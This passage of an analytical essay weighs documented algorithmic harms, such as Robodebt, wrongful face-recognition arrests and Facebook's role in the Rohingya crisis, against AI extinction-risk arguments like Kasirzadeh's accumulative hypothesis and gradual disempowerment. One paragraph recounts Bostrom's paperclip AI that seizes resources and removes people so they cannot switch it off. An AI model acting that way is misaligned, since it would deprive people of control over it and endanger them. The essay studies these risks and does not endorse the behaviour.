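Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, which suggests bias in the software, in policing or in both. But Dillon is white, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests. Better software would produce fewer false matches, but an officer could still arrest someone based on one. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer in a Reno case testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration.

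Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 over a bad cheque presented at a bank he was not in at the time. In November, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Osorio's suit against the detective go ahead, but he has not yet won it.

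### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best documented case of algorithmic harm linked to deaths. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight. If someone was out of work and on benefits for half a year and then earned A$26,000 in the other half, the average was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. People then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

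In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way had no proper legal basis, and it later repaid hundreds of thousands of people. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, then led a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She took evidence from the mothers of Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, two young men who killed themselves after the welfare agency pursued them for debts, and she was confident there had been other such deaths.

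This evidence supports the individual sense better than the American cases do, because witnesses testified under oath and the commission could compel officials to produce documents. It still does not show how many deaths the scheme caused. Critics often cite a government figure of 2,030 people who died after receiving a notice between July 2016 and October 2018, but that total covers deaths from every cause, and some of those people would have died in that period without a notice. To estimate the number the scheme caused, a researcher would need to compare the death rate among people who received notices with the rate among similar people who did not.

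### Facebook and the Rohingya

All these systems harmed people one at a time. Indiana's poor and Australia's welfare recipients are large groups, but neither was in danger of ceasing to exist as a community. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, did face that danger. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and that Myanmar's top generals should face investigation for genocide. Genocide, which means acts intended to destroy a group in whole or in part, is the legal idea closest to the group sense of "existential".

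Facebook's part in this is harder to establish. Its software first shows each user the posts it predicts they will react to, and also suggests groups to join and videos to watch. Posts that stir up fear and anger tend to get many reactions. The UN investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where for most users it was the internet, and they judged the company's response slow and ineffective. They did not measure Facebook's effect, but asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts and messages had led to violence.

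Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had actively spread and promoted hatred of the Rohingya, and that the parent company, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the abuses against them. Amnesty drew on interviews with refugees and on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one, from 2016, staff said 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendations. In another, they found that more than 70% of the views of a video by an anti-Rohingya monk came from automatic suggestions. Both findings are good evidence of how the software behaved. However, the first came from research on Germany and the second dates from after the 2017 attacks, so neither shows how much of the violence in Myanmar would have happened without the algorithms.

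Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. In reply to Amnesty, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's army accountable and that advice from the UN mission and others guided its work there. It did not address the charge against its algorithms. It had earlier turned down refugees' request that it fund a US$1 million education project in the camps, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

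The persecution of the Rohingya began long before Facebook existed. Army operations drove some 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, and a 1982 law left most of them without citizenship. In 2017 soldiers did much of the killing, and military staff had spread hatred manually through fake Facebook accounts. The campaign was an existential threat to the Rohingya in the group sense, and Facebook's software very probably made it worse, but neither the UN nor Amnesty found that the software itself was the existential threat.

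### What the records leave open

Only the Indiana study properly compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The alternative to an automated system is usually a human one, which has its own failings. Before the 1960s, white caseworkers in the United States used their discretion to keep Black families off welfare, as Eubanks points out in The Nation. Witnesses also pick out the wrong suspect without any software. Supporters of face recognition say it has helped solve killings and find missing people, and a list of wrongful arrests is not enough to tell whether it does more good than harm.

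It is also hard to tell how common these harms are. The 15 known arrests are a minimum, because a person may never learn that a match led the police to them, and someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never appear on any list. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many searches police run. Information on benefits algorithms is scarce too. Researchers at Upturn, an American non-profit, asked all 50 states for records on the algorithms that decide who gets home care through Medicaid. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that they obtained documents from fewer than half the states and could examine the algorithms of only five.

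Those five algorithms gave the same person very different results under the same federal requirement, so much of the outcome depended on the states' choices. In Nebraska, consultants offered to adjust the formula so that fewer current recipients would qualify. Osman and her colleagues compare such a formula to a dial that officials can turn to control spending. The Senate investigators were also cautious about blaming software, and said the insurers' refusals were troubling whether a machine or a person had made them.

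Better software would not have prevented the cuts if officials or executives wanted them. But automation can make a cut quicker and harder to fight. In 2016 a new algorithm in Arkansas cut the care hours of nearly half the people on the state's home-care programme. The state could have made the same cut by changing its written rules, but it would have had to invite public comment first.

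## Whether present harms and extinction risk are connected or compete

None of the systems in the documented cases came close to endangering humanity as a whole. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that harms of this size could still add up to a catastrophe that does. If she is right, Gebru and Hinton may have been worrying about different stages of one process. Many critics of extinction talk argue instead that attention to a possible catastrophe comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. Both views could be correct, since problems with a common cause can still compete for funding.

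### Two routes to catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) cites Hinton's remark about Gebru's concerns as an example of people separating existential risks from social ones. She still uses "existential" to mean a threat to humanity as a whole, and disputes only the usual account of how such a catastrophe would happen.

She calls that picture the decisive hypothesis. In it, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by very advanced AI ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes computers, factories and power supplies, and removes people because they might switch it off. The disaster has a single cause, and each gain in the AI's power makes the next gain easier.

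Under her own accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb a shock and recover. She takes the steps from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another:

1. An AI system causes a local disruption, such as a software fault or a trading error.
2. The damage spreads to whatever depends on that system. In a financial market, one bad trade can set off a chain of automated responses.
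3. Feedback enlarges it. A government extends surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. As such disruptions pile up, society loses its capacity to correct itself.
5. A trigger then pushes it past a critical threshold, and it collapses beyond recovery.

The trigger does not have to be unusually large. A country normally gets through a blackout because hospitals have generators, banks reopen and people believe official advice. If years of fraud, market shocks and faked broadcasts have weakened all three, a blackout of the same size can do far more damage.

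### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", set in a world that runs on AI assistants and connected devices. The letters stand for the troubles that have built up by 2040:

- Manipulation: AI assistants feed people personalized propaganda, and deepfakes make rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals turn household devices against power and communication networks, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs, and people can't tell authentic records from fakes.
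- Surveillance and erosion of Trust: democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
- Economic destabilization: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.
- Rights infringement: constant monitoring erodes privacy and free expression, and AI systems enable discriminatory profiling.

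In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets, already destabilized by AI, collapse. Riots follow. Social divisions deepened by years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

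Discrimination contributes very little to this collapse. Kasirzadeh includes it in an earlier list of AI's social risks, where she cites *Gender Shades*, but it has no letter of its own in MISTER. It appears briefly under rights infringement, as a source of unjust treatment and wider inequality. The collapse would not begin without the cyberattack, and society would be much better placed to recover without the economic breakdown. But the grids would still fail, the markets would still crash and the wars could still start even if there were no discriminatory profiling.

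Discrimination could play a larger part in a different scenario. People whom a welfare agency has falsely accused of fraud may ignore official instructions in an emergency, and propaganda works better where groups already resent each other. Kasirzadeh comes close to this idea when she mentions manipulators who amplify existing prejudices, but she does not develop it. She also says in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications, and that she chose those that could affect whole systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that uses the same division, does not include discrimination among its five headings under accumulative risk, which are the erosion of shared knowledge, concentrated power, mass unemployment, the locking-in of one set of values, and human enfeeblement.

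### Objections and later work

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This reply is the weakest step in her argument. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but economies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, as an existential one must be.

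The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is real, and that a model that accounts for it can help governments decide what to monitor. That is a fair case for monitoring, but a warning system needs some idea of where the critical thresholds lie, and she leaves open how to set them. She sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but she does not estimate the likelihood of either and leaves computer simulations to future research.

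Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who objected to the pause letter's use of her work, had earlier co-written *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). She and Bucknall argued that present-day AI could worsen other existential risks, in addition to the harm it does now. They left the question of how likely these effects are to later research.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most detailed account of a gradual route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, people lose their wages, governments rely on taxes from AI profits, and officials have less reason to listen to voters or fear protests. Each change makes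 the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it, and a state that supports its jobless citizens from AI revenue gains power over them. Humanity could permanently lose its influence without any cyberattack or machine revolt, and in the worst case people could not secure even basic necessities.

Many marginalized people already have little of this leverage. Employers do not depend on someone who is too ill to work, and politicians can ignore a migrant who has no vote. The theory might therefore help explain why institutions neglect some people now, as well as how they could come to neglect everyone. Kulveit and colleagues do not make that connection. In a footnote, they set aside the question of whether present systems are ethical or just, because their subject is the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

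Other papers that build on the idea also focus on work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a sequence in which AI displaces human labour and people then lose their autonomy. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to argue that AI safety should cover declining shared prosperity, because this decline could lead to polarization and instability.

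Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster while hardly anyone organizes against it. He finds this implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He expects major conflict, perhaps before very advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they think is coming.

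Robodebt gives him some support, since the government abandoned the scheme's method after a court challenge. But the scheme had run for four years by then, and resistance can also fail, as the machine-breakers' did. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder, since a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it early.

The accumulative hypothesis is a useful but narrow bridge between the two camps. It gives x-risk researchers a reason to study some present harms, and governments a reason to monitor small and large risks together. It does not support Whittaker's claim that current harms are already existential for the people who suffer them. On Kasirzadeh's account, a wrongly cancelled benefit bears on existential risk only if it helps to weaken society as a whole, but the person who loses it is in the same danger whether or not civilization collapses in 2040.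 The hypothesis could even work against small and poor communities, because their ruin would do little to destabilize the rest of the world. Anyone who ranked harms by their contribution to global collapse would put theirs near the bottom.

### The charge of distraction

In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini argues that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical existential ones diverts money and legislative attention from the victims of AI. She adds that companies claiming to fear their products might end humanity could show they mean it by not releasing them.

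Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a fuller argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the extinction statement came out. They accept that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but deny that preventing this should be a global priority. They think people using AI recklessly or maliciously will do serious damage long before an AI acts on its own, and they suspect that the rules industry leaders propose against rogue AI would entrench those leaders' power. They reason that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them would shut down their data centres. Since the companies have not, Lazar and his co-authors conclude that the signatories must think the danger is some way off, and that harms already happening should therefore come first. They also doubt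 that a society that neglects present risks would handle future ones well.

The argument about timing has weakened since 2023, because AI has advanced quickly and the wait may be short. A company's failure to shut down also doesn't show that its leaders feel safe, since they may fear that a rival would carry on. The last argument has held up better. A government that cannot give people a working appeal against a benefits algorithm has little practice in controlling anything more powerful.

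Several public bodies and campaigners have warned that concern about extinction could distract from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe. Janet Haven, the director of the research institute Data & Society, told the US Senate that lawmakers acted against nuclear weapons with clear evidence of what those weapons do, but have no equivalent evidence of an existential threat from AI. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) presents a joint letter asking the new US AI Safety Institute not to let emerging concerns overshadow known harms.

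Dan Hendrycks, whose organization published the extinction statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them, and that societies can manage several risks at once. That is true of societies, but a single committee or foundation still has to choose which risks to work on.

Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the statement and gather signatures, went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), arguing that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. For example, software that was supposed to allocate health care by need used past spending as a stand-in. American hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which rewards companies for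 releasing systems before they are safe. Brauner and Chan propose the same remedies for both problems: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects.

Audits and human oversight would have helped in several of the documented cases. The first shared cause fits less well, because some harmful systems, including Robodebt, have done what officials wanted. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would not protect people from harmful instructions. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

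### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether news about extinction makes people care less about present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

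The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The P value in brackets is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

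| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

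Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that one dose of extinction news doesn't crowd out concern for present harms, though years of such coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, they studied only the public, while Buolamwini was writing about money and legislation. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* lists regulators and AI researchers, as well as the public, among those whom extinction talk could distract. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, Hoes and Gilardi's result also leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suspect that vivid catastrophes overshadow slow harms in safety assessments too, because a dramatic event is easier to picture and a single failure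 easier to record. They argue this but did not measure it.

### Money and legislators' time

The evidence on institutions is thin, and most of it goes against the charge that concern about extinction risk distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the record of California Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. It also cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. On funding, it relies on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organizations were still receiving money and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling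 for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems.

These examples show that extinction talk did not drive present harms off the agenda, but they cannot show what would have happened without it. California's legislators spent time on the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom vetoed it. Laws against deepfakes do not help a person whose home care was cut by an algorithm. Protections against present harms can also disappear for reasons unrelated to extinction, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, citing American innovation.

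Even good figures might not settle the argument, because the two sides could measure different things. Suppose a regulator has 20 AI specialists, five of whom work on discrimination. Alarmed about extinction, the government doubles the staff to 40, eight of whom work on discrimination. Hendrycks could point to the three extra people, and Buolamwini to the fall in their share of the staff from 25% to 20%. Whether the alarm left victims of discrimination with less help depends on how many specialists the government would have hired for them without it.

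Some choices involve a trade-off, as Swoboda and colleagues accept. For example, removing biased and abusive content from training data may protect people from a model's errors about them but do little to prevent an AI takeover.
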